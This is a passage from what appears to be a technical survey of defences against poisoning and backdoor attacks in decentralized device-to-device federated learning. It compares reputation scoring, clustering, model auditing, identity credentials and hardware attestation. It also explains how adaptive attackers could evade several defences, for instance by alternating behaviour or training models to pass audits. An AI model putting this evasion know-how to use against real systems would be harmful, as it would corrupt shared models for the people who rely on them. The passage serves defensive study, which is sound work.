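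A server's operator can collect and label such a dataset for the whole task, but a phone in a D2D network has only its owner's data. If a city car uses its own update as the reference, an honest update trained on snowploughs may point the other way and score 0.

*Byzantine-robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested FLTrust with each device using its own data as the reference, in a simulation of ten devices with heterogeneous data. On CIFAR-10, plain averaging reached 50 per cent accuracy without an attack. FLTrust with local data fell to 10 per cent, the level of random guessing, under three untargeted attacks. Under flipped labels, it did worse than plain averaging, which reached 25 per cent.

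In DFL-Dual, each device starts by trusting only itself. It compares its neighbours' models and the data behind them, groups the neighbours by similarity, and extends trust to those that resemble it. The method needs neither a clean dataset nor an honest majority among the neighbours.

On CIFAR-10, DFL-Dual kept 49 to 50 per cent accuracy under all six attacks that Sun and colleagues tried, and backdoors succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. In a harder test, eight of the ten devices were malicious and the two honest ones were linked to each other. Accuracy was 44 to 46 per cent, but backdoors still succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time.

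The test with eight attackers shows that DFL-Dual can reject bad neighbours, but not that the devices gained much from cooperating. On MNIST, the two honest devices reached 96 per cent accuracy, about the same as ten devices reached without an attack, so they hardly needed data from other devices. The tables have no results for a device training alone for comparison. None of the six attacks was designed to defeat DFL-Dual. In the tests with fewer attackers, Sun and colleagues placed the attackers at random but kept the honest devices connected. An attacker who imitated the victim's data would be a more demanding test, because DFL-Dual trusts neighbours that look similar.

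### Remembering how neighbours behaved

A device can also judge a neighbour over many rounds. Bouhaddi and Adi (2025), in *Robust Peer-to-Peer Machine Learning Against Poisoning Attacks*, give a simple way to do so. In each round, device $i$ takes the median of the models it receives and measures the distance $d_{ij}$ from neighbour $j$'s model to that median. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of these distances, the neighbour's score and reputation are

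$$s_{ij}=e^{-d_{ij}/\sigma_i},\qquad r_{ij}\leftarrow\lambda\, r_{ij}+(1-\lambda)\,s_{ij}.$$

The device then weights each neighbour's model by its reputation. A large $\lambda$ makes reputations change slowly, so an honest neighbour with one unusual batch of data keeps most of its influence.

This formula alone does not bound an attacker's influence, because an extreme model increases $\sigma_i$ as well as its own distance. With three honest neighbours and one attacker, the attacker's score levels off at about 0.1, however extreme its model is. The attacker keeps about 2.4 per cent of the total weight, so it can still move the average any distance by sending a sufficiently extreme model. Clipping the received models first would fix this.

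Attackers who work together are harder to stop. If most of a device's neighbours send nearly the same poisoned model, that model becomes the median and those neighbours all earn high scores. In Bouhaddi and Adi's defence, a device therefore flags possible collusion if its neighbours agree closely and have good reputations while its own error stays high. It then relies mainly on its own model for a while. This check would probably miss a backdoor, which barely affects the error on ordinary data.

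#### Attackers who behave well first

A reputation is an average of past scores, so an attacker that has behaved well stays trusted for a while after it starts attacking. Suppose $\lambda=0.9$ and an attacker with a reputation of 1 starts sending models that score 0. Its reputation takes seven rounds to fall below 0.5. If it attacks only every second round and scores 1 in the others, its reputation settles around 0.5, and a device that accepts every neighbour with a reputation above 0.4 would never exclude it.

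With a smaller $\lambda$, a neighbour's score falls faster after bad behaviour but also recovers faster. An attacker whose backdoor looks like normal training doesn't need to alternate between good and bad behaviour, because its score never falls.

#### Neighbours who meet only briefly

Reputation needs repeated contact, which moving devices may not have. Bouhaddi and Adi start every neighbour at a reputation of 1, so a stranger has full influence in its first round. An attacker with a ruined reputation can return under a new identity and start again at 1. Starting strangers at 0 would prevent that, but with $\lambda=0.9$ a perfectly honest neighbour would then need seven rounds to reach 0.5, and two cars travelling in opposite directions may be out of range by then.

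Devices could share their records of one another so that each has a reputation even among devices it has never met, but attackers could then praise one another. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) uses one reputation system to select participants, weight their updates and reach agreement, without a trusted dataset. On a network of 1,000 machines at three cloud providers, with heterogeneous data and 20 per cent of machines Byzantine, it reached 72.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, within 0.5 percentage points of FLTrust with a server. This test was much closer to a real deployment than a simulation on one computer, although rented cloud machines are easier to keep track of than passing cars.

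A device's record can also cover behaviour that no single update reveals. In *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (2026), devices run a consensus protocol to agree on a common set of updates before combining them. A device loses trust if it sends different versions to different neighbours, fails to respond or supplies poor updates. When attackers sent inconsistent messages and flipped labels, the final model was more accurate than with BALANCE. The protocol directly addresses attacks such as state override, which depend on inconsistent messages. It took little time compared with local training, but the test used a cluster of connected machines, not a network whose devices join and leave.

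### Grouping similar updates

Some defences compare whole groups of devices instead of scoring each one against a median. In *SwarmShield* (Justine, Manamohan and colleagues, 2026), the devices elect a leader in every round.

The leader collects the weights of selected layers, usually the last ones, compresses them and uses them to group similar devices. Each device's trust score depends on how close it is to the centre of its group. The leader leaves out devices with low scores and weights the rest by trust. A blockchain records the scores so that nobody can change them without being noticed.

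Justine and colleagues report that SwarmShield improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 24.8 per cent. The four attacks they tested all corrupted training data, using false labels, heavy noise or two standard methods of altering images to mislead a model. None of these attacks adapts to SwarmShield. An attacker who kept its update near the centre of a group would earn a high score, and the blockchain would preserve that score without correcting it. Sparse D2D networks may also have no device that could act as leader, because the leader must collect updates from all the others.

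EnCAgg is designed for attackers who switch between good and bad behaviour. It judges updates afresh in every round, so an attacker gains nothing from a good record. In place of a history, the server must know at least two clients that are certainly honest. Each round has five steps:

1. The server finds the two directions in which the updates vary most and plots each update as a point on that plane.
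2. It sets a radius from the distances between the trusted clients' points, then groups points that lie close together.
3. It keeps the group that contains the trusted clients or lies nearest to them, along with isolated points that may be honest outliers.
4. A small neural network adds artificial points around the edge of the group, which can connect honest outliers to it.
5. The server groups the points again, discards whatever remains outside, and averages the original updates of the clients that are left.

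Without an attack, EnCAgg was 81.6 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.0 per cent for plain averaging. With 60 per cent of the 20 clients malicious, it stayed at least 80 per cent accurate under all three standard attacks, while most other defences fell below 20 per cent. The trusted clients supply information that the updates alone do not contain, so this result doesn't contradict the proof that no rule can withstand a malicious majority.

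Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack against EnCAgg. The attacker knows the method and all the honest updates, and adds a harmful shift at right angles to the two directions of greatest variation, which are the ones the server examines. A very large shift would be exposed because its own direction would become one of those two. With 60 per cent of devices malicious, EnCAgg kept 94.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 73.1 per cent for plain averaging. With 10 per cent malicious, the attack was too weak to reveal much about the defence, since even plain averaging kept 95.5 per cent.

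This evidence is stronger than the evidence for SwarmShield, although the experimental settings do not specify how different the clients' images were. The main obstacle in a D2D network is finding the trusted clients. A factory could designate a few well-guarded machines, and a person's phone could use their watch, but a car among unknown vehicles has no trusted client except itself.

### Testing received models for backdoors

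Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, propose that devices probe their neighbours' models with secret test inputs instead of only measuring the models' distance and direction. An attacker can keep both measurements close to normal, but should find it harder to prepare for the secret inputs. Each of these audits combines three tests.

The first feeds the model nonsense, such as random pixels or a meaningless string of words. An honest model should be unsure how to classify it, while a backdoored one may confidently choose the attacker's class. If $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability that the model gives to any class and $H$ is its uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

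$$p_{\max}\,(1-H).$$

The score is 0 if the model gives all classes equal probability and 1 if it gives one class all the probability. The device uses the highest score over several inputs.

An attacker could train the model to give low-confidence predictions on all nonsense inputs while still responding to the trigger. Pan and Tang argue that this makes the model's predictions change abruptly. Their second test therefore adds small random noise to the model's internal values and measures how much its predictions change.

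The third test looks for a few neurons that respond much more strongly than the rest. A small trigger barely changes the input but has to change the model's answer, which requires large weights somewhere. This reasoning doesn't apply to a backdoor on rare but natural inputs, such as images of an unusual vehicle. The vehicle differs plainly from others, so the model can single it out without unusually large weights.

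For each test, the device calculates how far a neighbour's result lies from the median result, in units of the median distance. If the three values are $Z_1$, $Z_2$ and $Z_3$, the neighbour scores

$$e^{-(Z_1+Z_2+Z_3)} .$$

This score updates a reputation that starts at 0.5, and the device rejects neighbours whose reputation is 0.4 or lower. By definition, at least half the neighbours lie one unit or more from the median on each test, so at least half score no more than 0.37 in any round. A neighbour that is always in that half will eventually be rejected, even if it is honest, and this is most likely to happen to devices with unusual data.

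#### Results

Pan and Tang simulated 20 devices, of which only four ran audits. The others gave half the weight to their own model, 45 per cent to auditing neighbours and 5 per cent to their other neighbours. The two tasks were classifying sentences from medical abstracts and recognising traffic signs. The attackers disguised their updates to pass checks of distance and direction. The table gives results, averaged over three runs, for a network with a few well-connected hubs in which 30 per cent of devices were malicious.

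| Defence | Text: accuracy | Text: attack success | Signs: accuracy | Signs: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71% | 59% | 79% | 60% |
| Krum | 71% | 40% | 76% | 67% |
| Trimmed mean | 72% | 46% | 78% | 27% |
| FLAME | 62% | 12% | 74% | 10% |
| Audits by randomly chosen devices | 69% | 29% | 84% | 13% |
| Audits by well-placed devices | 71% | 10% | 85% | 4% |

Well-placed audits stopped most backdoors without the loss of accuracy that FLAME caused. In a network where every device had the same number of links, the backdoor succeeded 5 per cent of the time on traffic signs with audits, but 19 per cent on text, compared with 7 per cent on text with FLAME. The results also varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of nearly 8 points in the success rate for the text task in the table.

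These attackers adapted to older defences but not to the audits. Pan and Tang have published their code and describe their test inputs, several of which follow fixed patterns, such as a checkerboard. An attacker could train a model to behave normally on those inputs. Fully random inputs would be harder to anticipate, but nobody has shown how well they would work against an attacker who trains a model to behave normally on random inputs in general.

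The placement of devices in the experiments also favoured the defence, because every auditing device was honest and had an honest majority among its neighbours. An attacker who took over an auditor would gain 45 per cent of the weight at any neighbour with no other auditor. Pan and Tang acknowledge that with extremely heterogeneous data, the tests cannot distinguish unusual honest models from malicious ones. They do not tabulate accuracy without an attack.

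#### What an audit costs

Audits require running a neighbour's model but not training it. For traffic signs, one audit uses about 40 inputs, including 16 genuine images that the device must have. A device that audits nine neighbours therefore evaluates about 350 inputs. If training on an image takes three times as much computation as evaluating it, one training pass over the device's own set of about 2,000 images is equivalent to roughly 6,000 evaluations. The audits would add about 6 per cent to the computation for that pass.

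The memory needed for an audit depends on the size of the model. The traffic-sign model has 270,000 weights and takes up about 1 megabyte, which a phone can easily handle. The text model has 67 million weights and takes up about 270 megabytes, and the device needs a copy from every neighbour it audits. A small sensor could not run such audits, but it could rely on a neighbour that does.

### Is learning together safer than learning alone?

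Each of these defences takes effort. Training alone would let a device avoid poisoned updates without them, but it would not protect a device whose own data an attacker has corrupted. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) compares training alone with federated learning under this kind of attack.

The data came from a simulated traffic network in which 94 vehicles had training data and the links changed as vehicles moved. Each vehicle trained a model to recognise messages from an attacker who floods the network. It shared this model with its neighbours and combined theirs by plain averaging. To plant a backdoor, the attacker changed the position in some training messages to a fixed point and labelled those messages harmless.

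A vehicle that trained alone, with 4 per cent of its data poisoned, accepted 88 per cent of malicious messages that carried the trigger. When the vehicles trained together, the attacker had to poison 70 of them to reach an average acceptance rate of 90 per cent. Poisoning ten vehicles gave an average of just over 20 per cent. Demir and colleagues conclude that learning together provides substantial resilience.

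That is true for a vehicle whose own data are poisoned, since its neighbours' models dilute the backdoor, but joint training may be worse for the network as a whole. If all 94 vehicles trained alone and ten had the backdoor, those ten would accept about 90 per cent of triggered messages. The other 84 would accept about 1.5 per cent, the rate for the one clean vehicle that Demir and colleagues tested. The average would be about 11 per cent, roughly half the figure for joint training, though it might be higher because the clean vehicle tested was the best performer. Still, cooperation seems to have protected the poisoned vehicles partly by spreading the backdoor to the others.

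The result also depends on the attackers corrupting only data. A single vehicle that forged its updates could have taken over its neighbours' models.

Demir and colleagues also tested two ways for vehicles to clean their own data before training. The first groups similar messages and removes those whose label does not fit their group. It caught 78 per cent of the poisoned messages but also flagged 27 per cent of the clean ones, and it improved the detection of malicious messages by an average of 23 per cent. The second removes messages with unusual positions. It processed the whole dataset in about half a second and improved detection by an average of 38 per cent. However, it checked only position, the feature that the attacker had changed, so it might miss a trigger in another feature. Neither method helps if the vehicle's owner is the attacker, because the owner can skip the cleaning.

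### How the defences compare

The last column of the table is an estimate based on each method's data and computing needs, because none of these studies ran its defence on phones or sensors.

| Defence | Extra information needed | Strongest attack tested | Malicious share | Result | Could a phone or sensor run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | Clean, representative dataset | Min-Max | 10–60% | CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 81% to 53% at 10% malicious and 19% at 60%; Mouri and colleagues found losses of only 7–9 points at 20% | The computation is light, but most devices lack the data |
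| DFL-Dual | None beyond the device's own model and data | Backdoor from *A Little Is Enough*, not adapted to DFL-Dual | Up to 80% | CIFAR-10 accuracy of 44–50%, compared with 50% for plain averaging without an attack; backdoors succeeded less than 5% of the time | Uncertain; the simulation used two powerful graphics cards |
| SwarmShield | Trust records and an elected leader | Altered training images and false labels | Several shares | Average accuracy improvement of 24.8% on CIFAR-10 | Possibly a phone; a sensor could hardly act as leader |
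| EnCAgg | At least two clients known to be honest | Attack designed against EnCAgg | 10–60% | 94.7% accuracy at 60% malicious, compared with 73.1% for plain averaging | A phone could, if it had trusted neighbours |
| Active auditing | Test inputs, some genuine data and honest auditing devices | Backdoor disguised in distance and direction, not adapted to the audits | 10–30% | Backdoor success of 4–19% at 30% malicious | A phone could audit small models; a sensor would rely on others |
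| Cleaning local data, with plain averaging | Access to the device's own training data | False labels and a backdoor based on position | 27–74% of vehicles | Detection of malicious messages improved by 23–38% on average | Probably both, for small datasets |

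## Defences that restrict who takes part and what they run

An aggregation rule that only compares updates with one another fails once half of them are malicious. An attacker who can create identities freely can always reach that share and exceed any number of malicious participants the operator has planned for.

A robust aggregation rule cannot enforce the limit on malicious participants that it depends on. Other defences have to make it harder to add malicious participants, for example by checking identities, checking the software devices run, or excluding devices that seem compromised.

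### What an identity check adds to a robust rule

In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) compared an identity check with robust aggregation rules. They split 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a model to predict deaths in hospital. A trusted issuer, such as a licensing board, gave each hospital a signed credential. In every round, each hospital had to record a fingerprint of its update in a shared ledger that accepted entries only from approved hospitals. The server ignored any update without a matching entry.

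In some runs, false hospitals joined in round 10 and trained on real records with reversed labels. In other runs, the largest real hospitals reversed their own labels. The table gives the chance that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Defence | 5 false hospitals | 10 false hospitals | 1 real hospital malicious | 2 real hospitals malicious |
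|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.74 | 0.25 | not tested | not tested |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.88 | 0.19 | not tested | not tested |
| Krum | 0.89 | 0.11 | not tested | not tested |
| Identity check, then plain averaging | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Identity check, then median | 0.89 (random updates) | 0.89 (random updates) | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The ledger accepted none of the 15,785 entries that false hospitals tried to make. This mainly confirms that the software works, because the identity check is designed to reject false hospitals whatever they send. The check gave no protection against real hospitals that attacked, but the median did, because the attackers were a minority of one or two among ten.

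Tertulino and colleagues also tested FoolsGold, which looks for false identities in the updates themselves and gives less weight to participants whose updates are alike. It stopped false hospitals that all sent the same update. But when five false hospitals each added different random noise, their updates were less alike than those of the honest hospitals, and by round 26 FoolsGold had given all the weight to the false ones.

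### Subscriber credentials as identities

Mobile operators already issue credentials in the form of SIM cards. Each card holds a secret key that lets the operator verify which subscription it belongs to, so a laptop posing as six cars would need six subscriptions. Buying enough subscriptions to outnumber a million phones would be expensive, but an attacker needs only a few to outnumber one device's neighbours. A device with four honest neighbours holds five honest models, including its own, so five malicious subscriptions are enough to supply half the models it holds. An operator could make this harder by limiting how many devices each customer may enrol.

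3GPP's *Security aspects of Proximity based Services (ProSe) in the 5G System (5GS)* (2025) requires support for mutual authentication on one-to-one links between devices. It also calls for measures against tracking, which make it harder to link a device's appearances over time. If neighbouring devices also cannot link these appearances, one subscriber might pose as several participants. The operator could prevent this by giving each device only one credential for federated learning per period.

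Identity checks do nothing against the attack that Mouri and colleagues describe, in which malware on many real phones poisons the model, because an infected phone still has a valid SIM card. The operator can withdraw a phone's credential, but only after someone notices the problem.

#### Out of coverage

The 5G specification requires that two devices can set up a secure link even when one or both are out of coverage. It also describes two ways for a device to authenticate when it reaches the network through a relay:

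- The device fetches keys from the operator while it is in coverage. The keys expire, and it then has to obtain new ones.
- The relay passes a challenge from the operator to the device, whose SIM card computes the answer. The relay sends this back, so only the relay needs a connection to the network.

Neither procedure lets two cars in a tunnel ask the operator about each other. They can check credentials they already hold, but not whether the operator has since withdrawn one. Short expiry times limit this risk but exclude honest devices that stay out of coverage for long. If credentials last a day, a compromised car can use a withdrawn one for at most a day, but an honest car that spends two days out of coverage loses access.

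### Proving which code ran

Remote attestation lets a device prove to another machine which software it is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains that this environment protects code and data even if an attacker controls the operating system. As *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) describes, the protected hardware produces a report containing a fingerprint of the running code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has endorsed. The recipient checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program.

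Training a large model entirely inside such an environment is often impractical, because most of these environments run on the main processor and cannot use a fast graphics chip. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, therefore designed Sentinel, which trains outside the protected environment and uses it to record what happens. Sentinel works as follows:

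1. The organisation running the training adds monitoring instructions to the training program.
2. In each round, the server sends every client the current model and a new random number, called a challenge.
3. The client trains. A recorder in the protected environment logs the order in which parts of the program run and how the program changes the weights, gradients and error. The learning rate, batch size and loaded dataset are read-only.
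4. The protected environment signs a fingerprint of the log, the update and the challenge. The challenge prevents the client from reusing an old report.
5. The server checks the signature and compares the log with what the approved program should do. It discards the update if they do not match.

The design assumes that attackers break in through software flaws, and it does not directly defend against physical tampering. It also relies on the privileged software that controls access to memory, so the guarantee would not hold if a phone's owner replaced that software.

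#### Results and overhead

Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 clients. The attackers redirected the program to a malicious training routine or replaced the finished update. The table shows results for the redirection attack on CIFAR-10, with each client holding images from half the classes.

| Defence | Accuracy under backdoor attack | Backdoor success | Accuracy under untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
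| Plain averaging | 63.5% | 38.5% | 57.5% |
| Krum | 45.0% | 99.9% | 6.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 63.0% | 44.0% | 58.0% |
| FLTrust | 64.0% | 28.3% | 63.5% |
| Sentinel | 64.5% | 0% | 64.8% |

Backdoors never succeeded against Sentinel in the tests. But both kinds of attack interfere with the program while it runs, which is what Sentinel monitors. Zhang and colleagues also do not give the share of malicious clients, so the other rows give little evidence of how many attackers those rules can withstand.

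The overhead measurements come from Raspberry Pi computers, which are more like phones and sensors than the machines in most studies. The measurements cover one training pass over 256 examples.

| Model and task | Time without Sentinel | Time with Sentinel | Extra memory | Report size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, photographs | 15.2 s | 18.2 s | 0.3% | 119 KB | 6 ms |
| Small image network, photographs | 2.1 s | 2.4 s | 0.3% | 16 KB | 3 ms |
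| Text network, film reviews | 19.1 s | 20.9 s | 0.4% | 10 KB | 2 ms |

Across all tests, training took 9 to 20 per cent longer. The reports grew roughly in proportion to the number of examples. At MobileNet's rate, five passes over 2,000 images would produce a report of about 4.6 megabytes. A D2D device with ten neighbours would have to receive about 46 megabytes of reports per round in addition to the models.

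Without a server, each neighbour would also have to supply a challenge and check the reports itself. But attestation could prevent some attacks specific to D2D learning. State override, for example, requires a different forged model for each neighbour, whereas the approved program produces a single update per round. For this to work, the reports would have to cover the averaging step as well as the training.

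### Correct code on poisoned data

A car owner who labels cyclists as empty road can pass attestation, just as they could pass a cryptographic proof of training. The attestation report is valid because the car runs the approved program, but that program computes a harmful update from the false labels.

Zhang and colleagues present Sentinel as a defence against data poisoning too, but it makes the dataset read-only just before training. It can therefore catch changes made during training but not false labels that were already there. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) describes a similar limit for a system that stores a fingerprint of the data in trusted hardware. A matching fingerprint shows that the data has not changed since the hardware recorded the fingerprint, but earlier tampering can still corrupt the training set.

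Cameras could sign images as they take them, which would make it harder to insert fake ones. But a signature does not guarantee that an image's label is correct, and a jammer can corrupt radio measurements before any device records them.

### Changing the participants

A moving-target defence keeps changing parts of a system so that an attacker cannot rely on them. In federated learning, it can change which devices exchange models.

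Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues tested this kind of defence without a server in *Leveraging MTD to Mitigate Poisoning Attacks in Decentralized FL with Non-IID Data* (2024). Each device compares other devices' models with its own and tests them on its own data. It then drops neighbours with poor results and links to devices with better ones. In a network of ten devices, seven of which trained on false labels, the honest devices scored above 0.7 on CIFAR-10. The score combines two kinds of classification error, and 1 is perfect. With standard aggregation rules, the score was below 0.2 when every device was linked to every other.

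The defended score was higher than the 0.58 that plain averaging reached without an attack. Feng and colleagues explain that devices tend to link to others with similar models, which reduces the effect of heterogeneous data. A device with unusual data may therefore have few partners. In a test with 20 devices, 30 per cent of them malicious, the score was only about 0.5. Backdoors also became more successful as the number of attackers grew, because backdoored models received much the same reputation scores as honest ones. The method lets a device consider every other device as a partner, which short-range radio would not allow.

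#### Predicting which devices are compromised

Kianpisheh, Taleb and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning based Moving Target Defence for Federated Learning against Poisoning Attack*, look for signs of a break-in instead of judging the updates. An attacker who takes over a device remotely has to send it traffic, so a small neural network examines ten consecutive records of a device's traffic and predicts whether the next one will belong to an attack.

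A second set of networks, one per device, selects the devices that take part in the next round. Their inputs include the predictions and the devices' processing speeds and radio link quality. They learn by trial and error to reduce the model's error and the time needed to update and use it. They get no reward if they select a device whose predicted chance of being compromised is at least 75 per cent.

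The simulation had ten devices in vehicles, driving at an average of 45 kilometres per hour around a grid of streets 400 metres wide. Two base stations combined the updates, so the devices did not exchange models directly. The "6G wireless model" calculates the transmission rate $R$ as

$$R=B\ln\left(1+\frac{P\,C\,d^{-5}}{N}\right),$$

where $B$ is the bandwidth, $P$ the transmission power, $N$ the noise, $d$ the distance to the base station and $C$ a constant. Doubling the distance thus cuts the received power by a factor of 32. The formula could describe many kinds of radio link and contains nothing unique to 6G.

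The chosen predictor had a false alarm rate of 24 per cent and missed 27 per cent of attacks. Another version was more accurate overall, at 88 per cent, but missed 88 per cent of attacks. Its accuracy was high only because most of the traffic was harmless.

In each run, the attacker compromised two to four devices. The shared model learned to recognise attempts to overload a network with traffic.

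| Situation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 92% |
| Reversed and enlarged updates, no defence | 5% |
| Same attack, two random devices excluded per round | up to 57% |
| Same attack, moving-target defence | up to 88% |
| *A Little Is Enough*, no defence | close to the level without an attack |
| *A Little Is Enough*, moving-target defence | up to 86% |

The defence excluded 92 to 96 per cent of malicious models under the crude attack and 87 to 94 per cent under the subtler one. But the subtler attack did little damage even without a defence, so excluding honest devices by mistake may have reduced accuracy more than the attack did. With eight honest devices, a false alarm rate of 24 per cent means about two are wrongly excluded per round. Kianpisheh and colleagues did not compare their method with a robust aggregation rule, which might have stopped the crude attack without excluding any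 devices.

The method was tested only on break-ins by a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, with other attacks left to future work. It would not detect a device owner who deliberately poisons the model, because that attack requires no break-in.

#### SecureDFL

*SecureDFL* (Javadpour, Ja'fari and colleagues, 2026) combines several defences for networks with more than one aggregating machine. Participants authenticate their messages, and aggregators add up encrypted updates without decrypting them. The system also tracks trust, checks updates at several points and learns when to reassign work between machines.

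Javadpour and colleagues tested SecureDFL in seven poisoning scenarios and on a small cluster of machines. It reduced the attack success rate by up to 98.5 per cent, with modest overhead. This is a relative reduction, equivalent to a fall from 60 to 0.9 per cent, for example.

They acknowledge that they have not fully analysed collusion, including collusion to manipulate trust. They also list extremely heterogeneous data and fully adaptive, multi-stage attacks as current limits. Neighbouring devices can easily meet these conditions, since their owners may cooperate and their data may differ greatly.

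### Energy, exclusion and dependence on an operator

Zhang and colleagues did not measure energy use. If a device draws about the same power throughout training, Sentinel's extra running time would increase the energy for training by 9 to 20 per cent. Sending and checking reports would use more energy. A car could easily supply the energy, but a battery-powered sensor might have to train less often.

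Restrictions can also remove the devices whose data the model most needs. A car that drives through remote mountains is more likely to lose coverage and have its credentials expire, and it may be the only one with pictures of snowploughs. Attestation excludes old phones and cheap sensors without suitable hardware. Before choosing such a defence, an operator should measure how much accuracy the model loses on the excluded devices' data.

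Identity checks restore some of the dependence on an operator that D2D learning was supposed to reduce. Direct links already depend on an operator to some extent, because under the 4G rules reproduced in itecspec's *ProSe direct communication*, a device outside coverage may start direct communication only if it already has radio settings for that area. Attestation adds dependence on the manufacturer that endorses the hardware's keys.

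Devices depend less on an operator that only issues credentials than on a server that averages their updates. The operator does not need to receive any updates, and training can continue for a while if its systems fail. But the operator can still exclude a competitor's devices or approve false ones. Tertulino and colleagues note that a careless or corrupt issuer makes Sybil attacks possible again.

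Their ledger lets every member see whom the issuer has approved, although it cannot prevent a bad approval. Ordinary digital certificates would exclude false identities just as well with almost no overhead, and Tertulino and colleagues recommend them where participants trust a single operator. The ledger is meant for participants who have no such operator, such as the competing companies that Perin and colleagues expect to share 6G networks. The median time to confirm an entry was 1.2 seconds on one public test network and 10.6 seconds on another. Two cars that pass each other may be out of range before the slower network confirms an entry.
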